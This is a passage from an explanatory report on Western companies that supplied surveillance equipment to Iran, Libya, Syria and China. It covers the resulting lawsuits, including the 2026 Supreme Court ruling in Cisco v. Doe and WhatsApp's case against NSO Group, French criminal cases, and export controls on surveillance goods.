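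The company said the petition was wrong about emails. Its statement, *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* (2009), says it supplied equipment only for monitoring local voice calls, with no deep packet inspection, web censorship or filtering. The company also defended doing business in Iran, telling the BBC (2009) that "on balance providing connectivity means there is a net benefit" and pointing to the information ordinary Iranians were sending out of the country on their phones. A spokesman doubted that Iran would have expanded its mobile network without the ability to tap it. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because a security state is unlikely to license a network it cannot monitor.

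The company was later more critical of itself in its *Statement to the European Parliament Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*, archived by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It called monitoring centres "problematic" and said it had stopped all such work in Iran in 2009. It also said that there were credible reports of Iran using telecommunications monitoring to suppress dissent, and that it should have understood the situation there better in advance.

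The evidence linking the equipment to particular people is much weaker. Lake (2009) reported the sale in the *Washington Times* two months before the election and interviewed Lily Mazaheri, a lawyer for Iranian dissidents. She suspected that the government had improved its monitoring, because it had recently arrested one of her clients over instant messages he had exchanged with her. If the company's description is accurate, its equipment could not have read those messages. Iran may have had other equipment, or may have got the messages from a computer or an informer.

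### Amesys in Libya

Amesys signed a contract with Libya in 2007 for an internet monitoring system called Eagle. The fullest account is FIDH's *L'affaire Amesys* (2016), although FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, is a party to the French criminal case against the company. *L'affaire Amesys* says Eagle could intercept communications across a whole country and pick out groups of people by criteria the user chose. A former French intelligence officer told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that they had tapped the entire country.

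Amesys's *Company Response* described a much smaller system, which covered a fraction of Libya's internet connections. The company said the system did not cover internet cafés, satellite connections, telephone lines or encrypted services such as Skype, and that only the Libyan authorities could operate it. The two accounts may describe different things, because the reach of such a system depends on how many lines have probes on them, and a product that can monitor a whole country may be installed on a few thousand connections.

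Amesys could also defend the sale on political grounds. The United Nations had lifted its embargo on Libya in 2003 as the country joined the fight against terrorism, and French and other foreign firms were returning. In December 2007 Muammar Gaddafi visited Paris as the French president's guest. French investigators later concluded that Eagle had needed no export authorisation, either as war material or as interception equipment.

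Still, the company very likely knew who its customer was. France's human rights minister publicly protested against Gaddafi's visit. Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of Libyan intelligence, represented Libya in the deal, and a Paris court had already sentenced him to life in prison for terrorism.

Libya has the strongest evidence of harm to identifiable people. Six Libyans, whom FIDH keeps anonymous, have told French judges that security agents tortured them and questioned them about their private messages:

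- A student from Tripoli said that agents questioned her from the morning of 16 February 2011 until two o'clock the next morning. They played her recordings of her Skype calls, showed her printed chats and demanded to know who was behind the usernames. She then spent three months in Abu Salim prison.
- An official from Benghazi was shown a file that included his last Facebook message before his arrest, and emails from his Yahoo account.
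- An official from Misrata gave up his email passwords after three days of torture. He believed that the agents already had everything the passwords could reveal.
- A man from Benghazi, arrested in December 2009 with his pregnant wife, was held for 89 days. FIDH infers from his case that Libya was using Eagle by then.

Some of them took their own files from the security offices when the regime fell in August 2011 and gave them to the French court. In 2015 the investigating judge added Libyan security archives that showed agents tracking activists by their email addresses.

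It is therefore well established that Libyan agents read the messages of people they tortured. It is reasonable to infer that Eagle captured the Yahoo and Facebook messages, but the inference is weak for others. One of the six, an artist, was questioned about his text messages and recordings of his phone calls, which Amesys says its system did not cover. The South African company VASTech had supplied Libya with separate interception equipment that could have captured them. The Skype recordings are harder to explain. Another supplier's product may have made them, or Amesys's description of Eagle may have been incomplete. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, the French judges had appointed a technical expert by April 2025, and the case was still open.

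### Area, Qosmos and the Syrian monitoring centre

On 2 October 2007 the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment (STE), the state company that owned the country's network, invited bids for a system to monitor all data communications in Syria. It wanted to follow 50 "hot targets" in real time and everyone else with a delay of a few minutes. Engineers told Privacy International that STE was a front for the intelligence agencies. One of them recalled that secret service men met him at Damascus airport and told him the project was really theirs.

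STE was fairly open about its aims. When it asked for email filtering equipment in December 2008, its director general explained that he meant "propaganda mail which has the shape of spam" rather than advertising. The following year it wanted to identify speakers by comparing a target's voice with every call in the country. VASTech and Advanced German Technology (AGT), a Dubai reseller, advised against this because of the cost and proposed searching a smaller set of calls.

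The bidders also had to swear, in notarised statements, that they had no business with Israel. The Italian company RCS, which was bidding with AGT, gladly did so. After their bid lost, AGT's managing director drafted a letter telling STE that the winner had done business in Israel. By contrast, several Western suppliers knew very little about who would use their products.

Area, an Italian company that began in 1996 by providing phone taps to Italian law enforcement, won the contract in 2009. IrpiMedia's *Surveillance tech and export licenses* (2023) dates the signing to March 2010, the day before Italy's president arrived in Syria on a state visit. Area's chief executive, Andrea Formenti, told Italian prosecutors that the company had asked the economic development ministry for permission and received it.

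Elgin and Silver (2011), in *Syria Crackdown Gets Italy Firm's Aid With U.S.-Europe Spy Gear*, used blueprints and accounts from people who had worked on the project to reveal the Italian company Area's surveillance system in Syria, priced at more than €13 million. Qosmos made the probes, and Utimaco supplied the equipment that linked the tapped lines to Area's monitoring centre. The American company NetApp made the storage for intercepted emails. Silver (2011), in *H-P Computers Underpin Syria Surveillance*, reported that the project also included more than $500,000 worth of Hewlett-Packard equipment. About 30 racks of computers stood in a Damascus telephone exchange, connected to some 40 terminals on the floor above. The contract required Area to train the Syrian agents who would use the terminals.

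None of these suppliers sold directly to Syria. NetApp's Italian subsidiary sold storage equipment to a vendor, which resold it to Area. NetApp said it knew of no sales to Syria. Utimaco's general manager said he rarely knew where partners installed his equipment and "wouldn't need to know". On 30 March 2011, two weeks after the protests began, NetApp employees in Italy emailed Area advice on configuring the new equipment. The emails show that NetApp staff helped with the installation, but they don't show that the staff knew where it was.

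The equipment had reached the port of Latakia in February 2011. By the time the story appeared in November, the government's crackdown had killed more than 3,000 people. Qosmos's chief executive said he would pull out because "it was not right to keep supporting this regime". Area announced its withdrawal on 28 November. Its lawyer, quoted in DW's *Watching the watchers* (2011), said that the system had never been operational, that work had been suspended for three months and that Area had never had a relationship with Syrian intelligence.

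The claim about the suspension needs qualification. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Area S.p.A* (2014), an Area technician flew to Syria on 3 September 2011 with American equipment for testing the system, installed it and trained STE staff to use it. Area paid a $100,000 penalty without admitting or denying the charge. The penalty concerned only the test equipment because, according to BIS's *Italian Company Agrees to $100,000 Penalty for Unlawful Technology Export to Syria* (2014), the monitoring system itself contained too little American content for BIS's rules to apply.

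No evidence has emerged that Area's system led to anyone's arrest, and it could not have done so if it never operated. A French judge dismissed a case against Qosmos in 2020 because of too little evidence of a causal link to torture. The finding is a poor guide to surveillance in Syria generally, because the government had other ways to monitor people. Internet providers had to keep traffic logs for six months, and a Syrian computer specialist told Privacy International that a security officer came to collect them. Ashour and Nasreddine (2025) used leaked Syrian intelligence files to show that military intelligence had obtained customer data from both of the country's mobile operators.

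A smaller system may also have worked. Purchase orders and bank transfers indicate that RCS supplied equipment in 2009 to monitor Syrians who used satellite internet. RCS's partner, AGT, says the project was never completed. The two companies had planned for an interception rate of 1 in 1,000, twice the highest rate they said they had seen in any country.

### The defence that every network must include interception

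Nokia Siemens Networks made the industry's main argument in 2009, when it pointed out that Iran, like the United States and EU countries, requires networks to include lawful interception. When an Iranian father and son sued, the company added in its *Response to lawsuit filed by Isa and Mehdi Saharkhiz* that interception had become standard because American and European governments insisted on it.

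The argument is sound for the switch. A manufacturer can hardly sell a modern mobile network without the interception function, and refusing to sell the network would leave people without phones. Governments took much the same view. As late as November 2011, a British minister told Parliament that surveillance technology needed no export licence because it had legitimate uses.

However, the law on networks doesn't oblige a manufacturer to sell the monitoring centre as well. Nokia Siemens Networks sold its monitoring centre business and carried on as a network supplier. The argument is even weaker for Eagle and Area's system, which were designed to search a country's internet traffic for people the authorities had not yet identified. It does not apply to spyware at all, since no network standard requires anyone to break into a phone. IrpiMedia reports that Hermit, a spyware program developed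 by RCS, has been used in Italy and in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state.

Even the standard function depends on independent courts to prevent abuse, and the manufacturer cannot supply those. In Italy a judge must authorise a wiretap, and the recordings can be challenged in court. Where the security service issues its own orders and no independent court reviews them, it can use the same equipment to listen to whomever it likes, and the interception is still lawful under local law. This takes little technology. Elgin and Silver recall an earlier investigation by Bloomberg, their news agency, which found that interrogators in Bahrain had confronted human rights activists with transcripts of their text messages, produced by European equipment.

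A seller who accepts this has to judge other countries' courts, and Formenti reasonably objects to that. He wants governments to say clearly which countries and organisations companies may supply, and he has proposed an independent body, similar to election observers, to check that buyers keep to the terms of the licence. His own case was easy to judge, though. The United States had banned most exports to Syria since 2004, and in July 2010, seven months before Area's equipment arrived, Human Rights Watch described the prosecution of Syrian bloggers and dissidents. But his government had approved the sale, and its president had gone to Damascus to improve relations.

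Telephone networks can also outlast the governments in power when they were built. Utimaco's interception technology reached Myanmar through the Norwegian operator Telenor in 2021, the year the army overthrew the elected government. IrpiMedia reports fears that the military regime has used it against dissidents.

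## Lawsuits against the companies that sold the equipment

A lawsuit claiming that Cisco helped Chinese police find and torture Falun Gong followers lasted fifteen years without going to trial. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided the case on a point of law, and its reasoning also closed the main route foreign victims had used to sue American companies over abuses abroad. Such suits had rarely succeeded before then, and they often failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the claims were true.

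### What a victim had to prove

Most of these cases relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), a one-sentence law from 1789 that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court in New York let a Paraguayan father sue the man he accused of torturing his son to death. Later plaintiffs also sued companies, which had money and were easier to find than individual secret police officers. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 (TVPA) lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, but not a company.

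Under the older statute, a victim first had to show that the state had committed a wrong that international law clearly defines. Torture and unlawful killing generally qualified, but in *Sosa* (2004) the Supreme Court rejected a claim for arbitrary detention because the rule against it was too vague. Surveillance is not among the seven wrongs that Cisco's accusers listed. A person the police had watched but never arrested would probably have had no case.

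Plaintiffs must also show that the company's help had a substantial effect on the wrong. This is difficult with general-purpose equipment, because the seller can argue that the police would have found the same people anyway, through informers or paper files. The evidence that could settle the question is usually in a police archive that plaintiffs cannot reach. The Libyans who took their own files from the security offices in 2011 are a rare exception.

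American appeals courts disagreed about what state of mind plaintiffs had to prove. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, required proof that the company had acted with the purpose of helping the abuse, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required only knowledge. The difference matters a great deal to a commercial supplier. A company that keeps delivering after reading about torture in its customer's prisons knows what is happening, but its purpose is to get paid. Under the Second Circuit's test, it loses only if there are signs that it shared the customer's aim.

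Finally, the case needed a link to the United States. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reviewed the limits in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The Court had ruled in 2013 that the statute does not cover wrongs committed abroad, in 2018 that it does not cover foreign companies, and in 2021 that general corporate decisions made in the United States are not enough. The 2018 ruling alone barred suits under the statute against Amesys, Area and Nokia Siemens Networks. A suit over IBM's work in China would have had to show what IBM's staff did in the United States, but much of the published evidence is about its staff and agents in China.

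### Apartheid and Yahoo

Starting in 2002, victims of apartheid in South Africa sued dozens of companies, including IBM and Ford, in US courts. The Second Circuit revived the litigation in 2007. One of its judges, Robert Katzmann, traced accomplice liability back to the Nuremberg trials, and the Ninth Circuit later adopted his analysis in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023). South Africa's government initially opposed the suits but dropped its objection in 2009.

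A trial judge dismissed the claims against IBM and Ford in 2014, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2015. The claims against Ford failed the territorial test because its South African subsidiary had carried out the alleged conduct. The claims against IBM got further. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had designed, in the United States, an identity-document system for Bophuthatswana, one of the "homelands" that the apartheid state used to strip black South Africans of their citizenship. The court accepted that this was American conduct, but it saw nothing to suggest that IBM's purpose in building a system to collect population data was to take away anyone's citizenship, so the claim failed. The result might well have been different if the plaintiffs had only needed to show that IBM knew how the system would be used.

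The case against Yahoo was simpler to prove. Yahoo's business in China gave the police account information that helped identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a Communist Party directive to a website abroad. In 2005, judges sentenced him to ten years in prison and cited Yahoo's information in their verdict. Wang Xiaoning, a dissident with a similar case, sued Yahoo in California in 2007, and Shi joined the suit. Yahoo argued that its employees in China had to obey Chinese law. It settled on private terms that November, a week after members of Congress berated its executives at a hearing, and promised to fund help for dissidents.

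No judge ruled on whether Yahoo was liable, so the settlement set no precedent. Yahoo probably settled more because of the hearing than because of the statute. The case also differs from the equipment cases because Yahoo handed over the records of particular people, while a company that sells a router or a database never learns the names of the people targeted.

### The complaint against Cisco

Thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen, all connected with Falun Gong, sued Cisco in 2011, along with John Chambers, then its chief executive, and Fredy Cheung, a vice president of Cisco China. According to the Ninth Circuit's account of their allegations, Chambers began meeting China's president, Jiang Zemin, in 1998 to discuss the aims of the Golden Shield. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco's brochures at Beijing trade shows presented its services as useful for the *douzheng*, or "violent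 struggle", against Falun Gong, and that the police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a design for a national network.

The plaintiffs' claims about what Cisco built next matter much more. According to the complaint, Cisco supplied a library of "signatures", patterns typical of Falun Gong activity online, which let the system identify individual followers, and it added new signatures in its regular security upgrades. The plaintiffs said an email tool called Ironport could catch the pictures that followers liked to forward to each other, and databases held "lifetime" profiles covering each follower's family, contacts and earlier interrogations. They also said Cisco trained officers of the agency in charge of the campaign, and that engineers in San Jose, California, designed and maintained the whole system.

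The plaintiffs described beatings with steel rods, electric shocks and force-feeding. Some said interrogators had used the stored information against them. Wang Weiyu said officers had used what they knew about his wife, and had threatened her, to make him renounce his beliefs. One plaintiff sued on behalf of a relative who had died from beatings in custody.

When ruling on a first motion to dismiss, American judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask only whether the law would then give them a remedy. Cisco, which disputes the allegations, never had to answer them with evidence. A 2008 Cisco presentation, which included a boast about identifying Falun Gong material, gives the claims about marketing some independent support. To support the claims about custom engineering, the plaintiffs would have needed Cisco's internal records, which they could usually demand only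 after the case survived that motion.

Judge Edward Davila dismissed the suit in 2014. He ruled that the plaintiffs had not tied the abuses closely enough to the United States, and had not shown that Cisco's help substantially affected what happened to them or that Cisco knew it would. According to Bloomberg (2023), he nonetheless found it plausible that police used software customised by Cisco to track believers. He also rejected the TVPA claim that Charles Lee, the American plaintiff, had brought against the two executives, because he read that law as not covering accomplices.

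The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide two other cases. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of the dismissal. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting, that helping knowingly is enough, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the company knew of the abuses and that its help had a substantial effect on them. The company's work in San Jose connected the claims against it closely enough with the United States. The executives' own actions did not have a close enough connection, so the court upheld the dismissal of the ATS claims against them, but it revived Lee's torture claim.

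Judge Morgan Christen agreed with the majority about the torture claim and called its reasoning on accomplice liability "careful and cogent". She dissented on the Alien Tort Statute claims because a verdict against Cisco would require finding that the Chinese Communist Party and the police ministry had broken international law. Six more judges objected when the court declined to rehear the case in 2024.

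Cisco then asked the Supreme Court to decide three questions: whether the ATS allows suits against accomplices, whether an accomplice needs purpose or only knowledge, and whether the TVPA covers accomplices. In January 2026 the Court agreed to hear the case but left out the second question (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026). The justices therefore never decided the issue on which the claim against IBM had failed.

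### Justice Barrett's opinion

The Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026, by six votes to three on the ATS. Barrett began with the distinction that decides the case, between a court's power to hear a type of dispute and a person's right to sue, which lawyers call a "cause of action". She wrote that the ATS gives courts the power but gives no one the right to sue. In *Sosa* the Court had accepted this too, but had left judges narrow discretion to recognise new causes of action when a rule of international law was clear enough and doing so seemed prudent.

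Barrett argues against that discretion on two grounds. First, even when the defendant is American, a court usually has to examine terrible acts by a foreign state, and its rulings can cause foreign policy trouble that judges are badly placed to foresee. Second, Congress can weigh the advantages and drawbacks of a new kind of liability, and the Constitution expressly gives it the power to define offences against the law of nations.

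The decisions that followed *Sosa* had made judges far stricter about creating any kind of cause of action. They now had to refuse if they had even one sound reason to think Congress might doubt the need for a remedy. Barrett reasoned that a suit over international law always provides such a reason, because it could have effects abroad. Congress had also already created its own remedy in the TVPA. She concluded that the cases in which a court could properly recognise a new claim are a "null set". She added that nobody could have relied on the old rule, because the Supreme Court had never used it to create a claim.

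This went further than Cisco needed. The company had asked whether it could be sued as an alleged accomplice. Barrett answered that foreigners have no claim under the ATS for the torture, forced labour or disappearances themselves, so there is nothing for an accomplice to be liable for. She left in place claims for the three wrongs that courts recognised in 1789 (piracy, violation of safe conducts and offences against ambassadors), but these don't help victims of surveillance.

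On the TVPA, she relied on the word "subjects". To subject someone to torture is to cause them to undergo it, while an accomplice may be one or more steps away from the torturer. The Court had also held in a 1994 securities fraud case that accomplices are not liable under a law that does not mention aiding and abetting, and the TVPA does not mention it. A commander who orders torture can still face a claim. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with this result, making the vote on the TVPA eight to one, but they rejected the idea that Congress must use particular words to make accomplices liable.

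### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have let the case go ahead under the existing test. Cisco had not disputed that all seven alleged wrongs were universally recognised, or that international law holds accomplices responsible. It relied partly on the 1994 securities decision, which she thought had little bearing on a statute that refers to international law. Cisco also argued that suits against accomplices always endanger foreign policy, but she thought judges should consider that case by case. Here both Congress and the executive had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years. China was not a defendant and had filed no objection, although it had in an earlier case. Some governments have even supported ATS suits, including the Philippines, which wanted the suit against the estate of its former dictator Ferdinand Marcos to proceed.

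The U.S. government's position weakens part of this argument. The United States condemned the persecution, but it also filed a brief supporting Cisco, so the executive branch, which conducts foreign policy, did not want this kind of suit.

Her historical argument is harder to answer. In the 1790s Americans abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, and other Americans helped plunder a British colony in Sierra Leone. Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general wrote opinions saying that the victims could sue under the ATS or in the courts it had empowered. None of these incidents involved piracy at sea, safe conducts or ambassadors. She asked why judges may recognise those three unwritten claims but not others that are just as well established. Barrett replied that lawyers of that era thought such claims already existed in the common law and that judges only found them, whereas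 a judge who recognised a new one today would be making law.

Sotomayor also accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Congress could have changed the rule at any time after 2004 and had not. Congress passed the TVPA in 1991 as a supplement to the older statute, though the majority treated it as a substitute. A House committee wrote at the time that the older statute should "remain intact" for other claims. This history is fairly strong evidence against Barrett's reading of what Congress wanted, but her argument about the general role of judges does not depend on it.

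She also disagreed that the suits had got out of hand. She cited a 2022 study by the legal scholars Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle, who found only 300 ATS suits in the statute's whole history, of which 52 had succeeded. Barrett cited the same study as evidence that some defendants had paid multimillion-dollar settlements.

Only Sotomayor argued that the TVPA covers accomplices. She wrote that someone who rounds people up and delivers them to a secret prison has subjected them to torture, even if another person inflicts it. All sides accepted that the law covers commanders who knew, or should have known, what their subordinates were doing and failed to stop it. She thought it odd for the law to cover those commanders but not someone who supplies the tools.

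### The reception of the ruling

Business groups had wanted this result for a long time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*) filed briefs in 2025 and 2026, and the earlier one urged the justices to take the case and reject suits against accomplices. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, stressed that Commerce Department rules had allowed Cisco to sell networking equipment to the Chinese police. The argument has force because the government decides which exports are acceptable, and a company that follows the rules has reason to be aggrieved if a jury later makes it pay for the same sale. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) welcomed what may be the end of an effort by academics and activists to bring cases about foreign abuses to American courts.

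The Washington Legal Foundation wrongly said that the Ninth Circuit had cited evidence and held that Cisco must stand trial. The court had only assumed the allegations to be true and sent the case back, and Cisco could still have won without a trial. Calling a sale "lawful" also means less than it seems to, because most ordinary network equipment needs no licence, so in many cases no official ever considered what the police would do with it.

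It is harder to say whether a ruling against Cisco would have endangered sellers of standard products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the appeals court in EFF (2016) that a decision for the plaintiffs would not create liability merely for selling general-purpose goods. That is right on the facts alleged, because the plaintiffs' case rested on custom features aimed at a religious group. But an innocent company could still spend years and a lot of money on a lawsuit before the court has enough facts to tell a custom design from a standard one. Business groups worry about this as much as about losing.

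Critics of the decision and lawyers who advise companies describe its effect in similar terms. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026) says it severely curbs, if not ends, any real chance of suing American companies for complicity in torture, forced labour or genocide. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road?* (2026) says it effectively ends modern litigation under the Alien Tort Statute.

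The decision also affects lawsuits outside the technology industry. Within three weeks, the military contractor CACI had relied on it in a brief appealing a judgment over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), whose lawyers represent the victims, posted the brief.

### WhatsApp against NSO Group

In 2019, Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's own systems. WhatsApp sued NSO that year. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), it argued that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), a similar California law, and WhatsApp's terms of service. The suit did not involve claims about torture or the law of nations.

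Suing NSO under the hacking law let WhatsApp avoid most of the obstacles that the Falun Gong plaintiffs faced. Congress had already written a right to sue into that law. The wrong was the break-in itself, so WhatsApp did not have to prove what any government did with the stolen messages. WhatsApp also accused NSO of taking part in the break-in, not of helping someone else do it. NSO replied that its customers chose the targets and that it deserved the immunity of the governments it served. American courts rejected the immunity claim in 2020 and 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit (re hacking WhatsApp users)*.

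WhatsApp won on liability against NSO Group in late 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded it about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages that October to about $4 million, roughly nine times the compensation, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190.

The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, which may matter more than the damages. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). NSO has appealed the liability finding, the damages and the order. In December 2025 she refused to suspend the order during the appeal, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to win (Mealey's, *Stay Of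 Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links. Hamilton refused on 16 October (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Meta's evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with features Meta associated with NSO's testing. The company would not say exactly how he had found them, for fear of helping spyware makers avoid detection, and Hamilton said that it had taken a "calculated risk" by holding back detail. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over similar concerns about disclosure.

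The people whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had less success in court than the platform. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in California in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus infections of their colleagues' iPhones. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because he thought it belonged in a foreign court. An appeals court revived it, but the trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says the journalists will appeal.

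Hacking law would also be of little help against most of the companies in the earlier cases, because it punishes access without permission. When Area's engineers connected their probes in Damascus, they had permission from their customer, which owned the network.

### The French criminal cases

France treats complicity in torture as a crime, and victims can join the proceedings. A judge leads the inquiry and can order searches, hear witnesses abroad and appoint experts, so victims do not need to obtain the company's files themselves. Prosecutors can also easily show a link to France when the supplier is French.

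The case against Amesys over the Eagle system in Libya is the most advanced. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation in May 2012, and an appeal court let it proceed in January 2013, according to the chronology in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. In 2017 the judges made Amesys an "assisted witness", a status between witness and suspect. On 18 June 2021 they charged the company and its former chief executive, Philippe Vannier, with complicity in torture, SecurityWeek reported. Three other people connected with the company also faced charges. The Paris appeal court upheld the charges in November 2022.

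In a statement published by FIDH, Patrick Baudouin, a lawyer and president of France's Human Rights League, said he hoped the case would lead to the first French trial of a company for complicity in torture. The inquiry was still open in April 2025, and no trial had begun. Amesys says it broke no French, European or international law.

French judges also charged three current and former executives of Nexa Technologies in 2021 with complicity in torture and forced disappearances over sales to Egypt under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. A charge at this point in a French inquiry means that the judges see serious signs of an offence. It is far short of a conviction, and an appeal court can still annul it.

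The Qosmos case over Syria was dismissed in 2020 before reaching trial. In the Libyan case, experts still have to work out which machine captured the victims' messages. French law has avoided the American disputes over who may sue, but the judges must establish what the equipment did, and after more than a decade they have not finished.

### The routes still open

Victims can still bring ordinary claims for wrongful death or injury in American courts, under the law of a US state or of the country where the harm occurred. Such claims have sometimes worked after ATS claims failed. Indonesian villagers who blamed ExxonMobil for abuses by soldiers guarding its gas field lost their ATS claims but kept their ordinary ones, and the company settled in 2023. In 2024 a Florida jury applied Colombian law and ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay about $38 million to the families of men killed by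 paramilitaries it had financed. But neither case depended on proving how a computer system worked, and time limits are often short. A claim under Chinese law that Cisco had wrongly helped the Chinese police would almost certainly fail.

Under the TVPA, victims can still sue individuals who torture or order torture, but those individuals are very unlikely to include a supplier's staff. Platforms can sue under hacking law, as WhatsApp did, and so can the owners of hacked phones if a court accepts that their case belongs in the United States. Foreign suppliers can still be sued in their own countries' courts, such as those in France.

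Congress could reopen the main route, since Barrett's reasoning leaves that decision to lawmakers. It could add a right to sue for listed abuses to the ATS and extend the TVPA to cover companies and anyone who aids and abets torture. Congress has passed similar laws before. A 2016 law lets victims of certain terrorist attacks sue people who knowingly give the attackers substantial assistance, and since 2008 federal law has allowed suits against anyone who knowingly profits from a venture that uses forced labour.

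The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Durbin, Brown Introduce Legislation To Clarify Critical Tool* describes a bill, once proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Sherrod Brown, stating that the ATS applies to abuses abroad. That would have dealt with the territorial limit, but since June 2026 it would not be enough to let victims sue, because they would still lack a cause of action. Congress would also have to choose between a knowledge test and a purpose test, and under a purpose test most commercial suppliers would escape liability, as IBM did. American courts normally apply new liabilities only to later conduct, so even a generous law would not help the Falun Gong plaintiffs unless Congress expressly made it retroactive.

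## Export controls on listed surveillance goods

Export controls let a government stop goods before they leave the country, whereas a court can act only after the harm. Most controls list specific goods. This works well for thumbscrews, which have one use, but much less well for computers. Most reforms since 1989 have tried to define surveillance equipment precisely enough to cover it without also covering the ordinary networks it runs on.

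### The ban on police equipment for China

The United States suspended arms sales to China on 5 June 1989, the day after troops killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. On 16 February 1990, a new law also stopped licences for crime-control items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It continued the suspension of exports of arms and of satellites for launch in China, and barred exports of nuclear goods that China might divert to a bomb (Congressional Research Service, 2005). A president can lift these restrictions by reporting to Congress that China has made progress on political reform or that lifting them is in the national interest.

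Most of the crime-control items would have been familiar to police in 1989. As of April 2026, the codes in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Control Policy* cover short-barrelled shotguns, batons, police helmets and shields, polygraphs, fingerprint computers and police-model infrared viewers. BIS generally approves licences to export these items unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that the buyer will use them to abuse human rights. It generally refuses licences to export implements of torture to any country, including Canada.

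One stated purpose of these controls is to "distance the United States" from abuses. The ban on exports to China probably achieved that for batons and fingerprint computers, but Chinese police could still get them elsewhere because only the United States imposed it. The ban also did not affect much of what American companies sold for the Golden Shield because, as sanctions experts told Kang, it does not account for newer technologies.

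The United States also controls exports of devices for secret listening. An exporter needs a licence to send a device to any country, even a close ally, if the device's design makes it "primarily useful" for intercepting communications without the speakers' knowledge. BIS's examples include a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and a microphone in a cufflink. Ordinary directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events are exempt. BIS generally approves licences for telephone and internet companies exporting in the normal course of business and for American public bodies, and refuses most others.

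### The 2013 test for internet surveillance systems

French investigators concluded that Amesys had needed no export authorisation to sell its Eagle system to Libya. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members filled part of that gap in 2013, when they added internet surveillance systems to their common list. The entry, which the United States and the EU both number 5A001.j, applies only to a system that meets all six of these conditions:

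1. It works on a "carrier class" network, such as a national internet backbone.
2. It analyses traffic at the application layer, which means it can recognise an email or a chat and not just the packets that carry it.
3. It extracts selected content and metadata, for example messages, attachments or voice calls.
4. It indexes what it has extracted.
5. Its makers specially designed it to search by "hard selectors", which are details that belong to a person, such as a name, an email address or a phone number.
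6. Its makers also specially designed it to map the relationships of a person or a group.

Systems specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network are exempt even if they meet the conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the entry covers large systems that governments buy from contractors to tap a national or regional backbone. It does not cover equipment that can handle only a university campus or a neighbourhood, or systems that can follow only a few people at a time. The bureau sets no numerical threshold because backbones vary so much in size. It also says that it does not regard firewalls, security monitoring tools or civil telecommunications equipment as surveillance systems.

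A system must meet every condition to be listed, so one missing feature can exempt it. Accounts of Eagle's reach differ, and it is unclear whether it would have met the condition on scale. The mapping condition is harder to justify. The Libyan agents who showed prisoners their own emails did not need a map of the prisoners' friends. A system that let agents read everyone's messages without mapping relationships would fall outside the entry, as would one that only searched for forbidden words.

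### Intrusion software and the researchers' objections

The second addition of 2013 concerned intrusion software, which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes the device run outside instructions. The control covers the systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself. With a product like Pegasus, the customer's console for sending out and directing the spyware would need a licence, but the hidden program on a journalist's phone would not. One advantage is that a victim can send an infected file to a foreign laboratory without applying for an export licence.

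The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. The proposal drew almost 300 comments. Security researchers were alarmed and argued that the definitions covered far more than spyware, that licences would burden honest businesses, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research.

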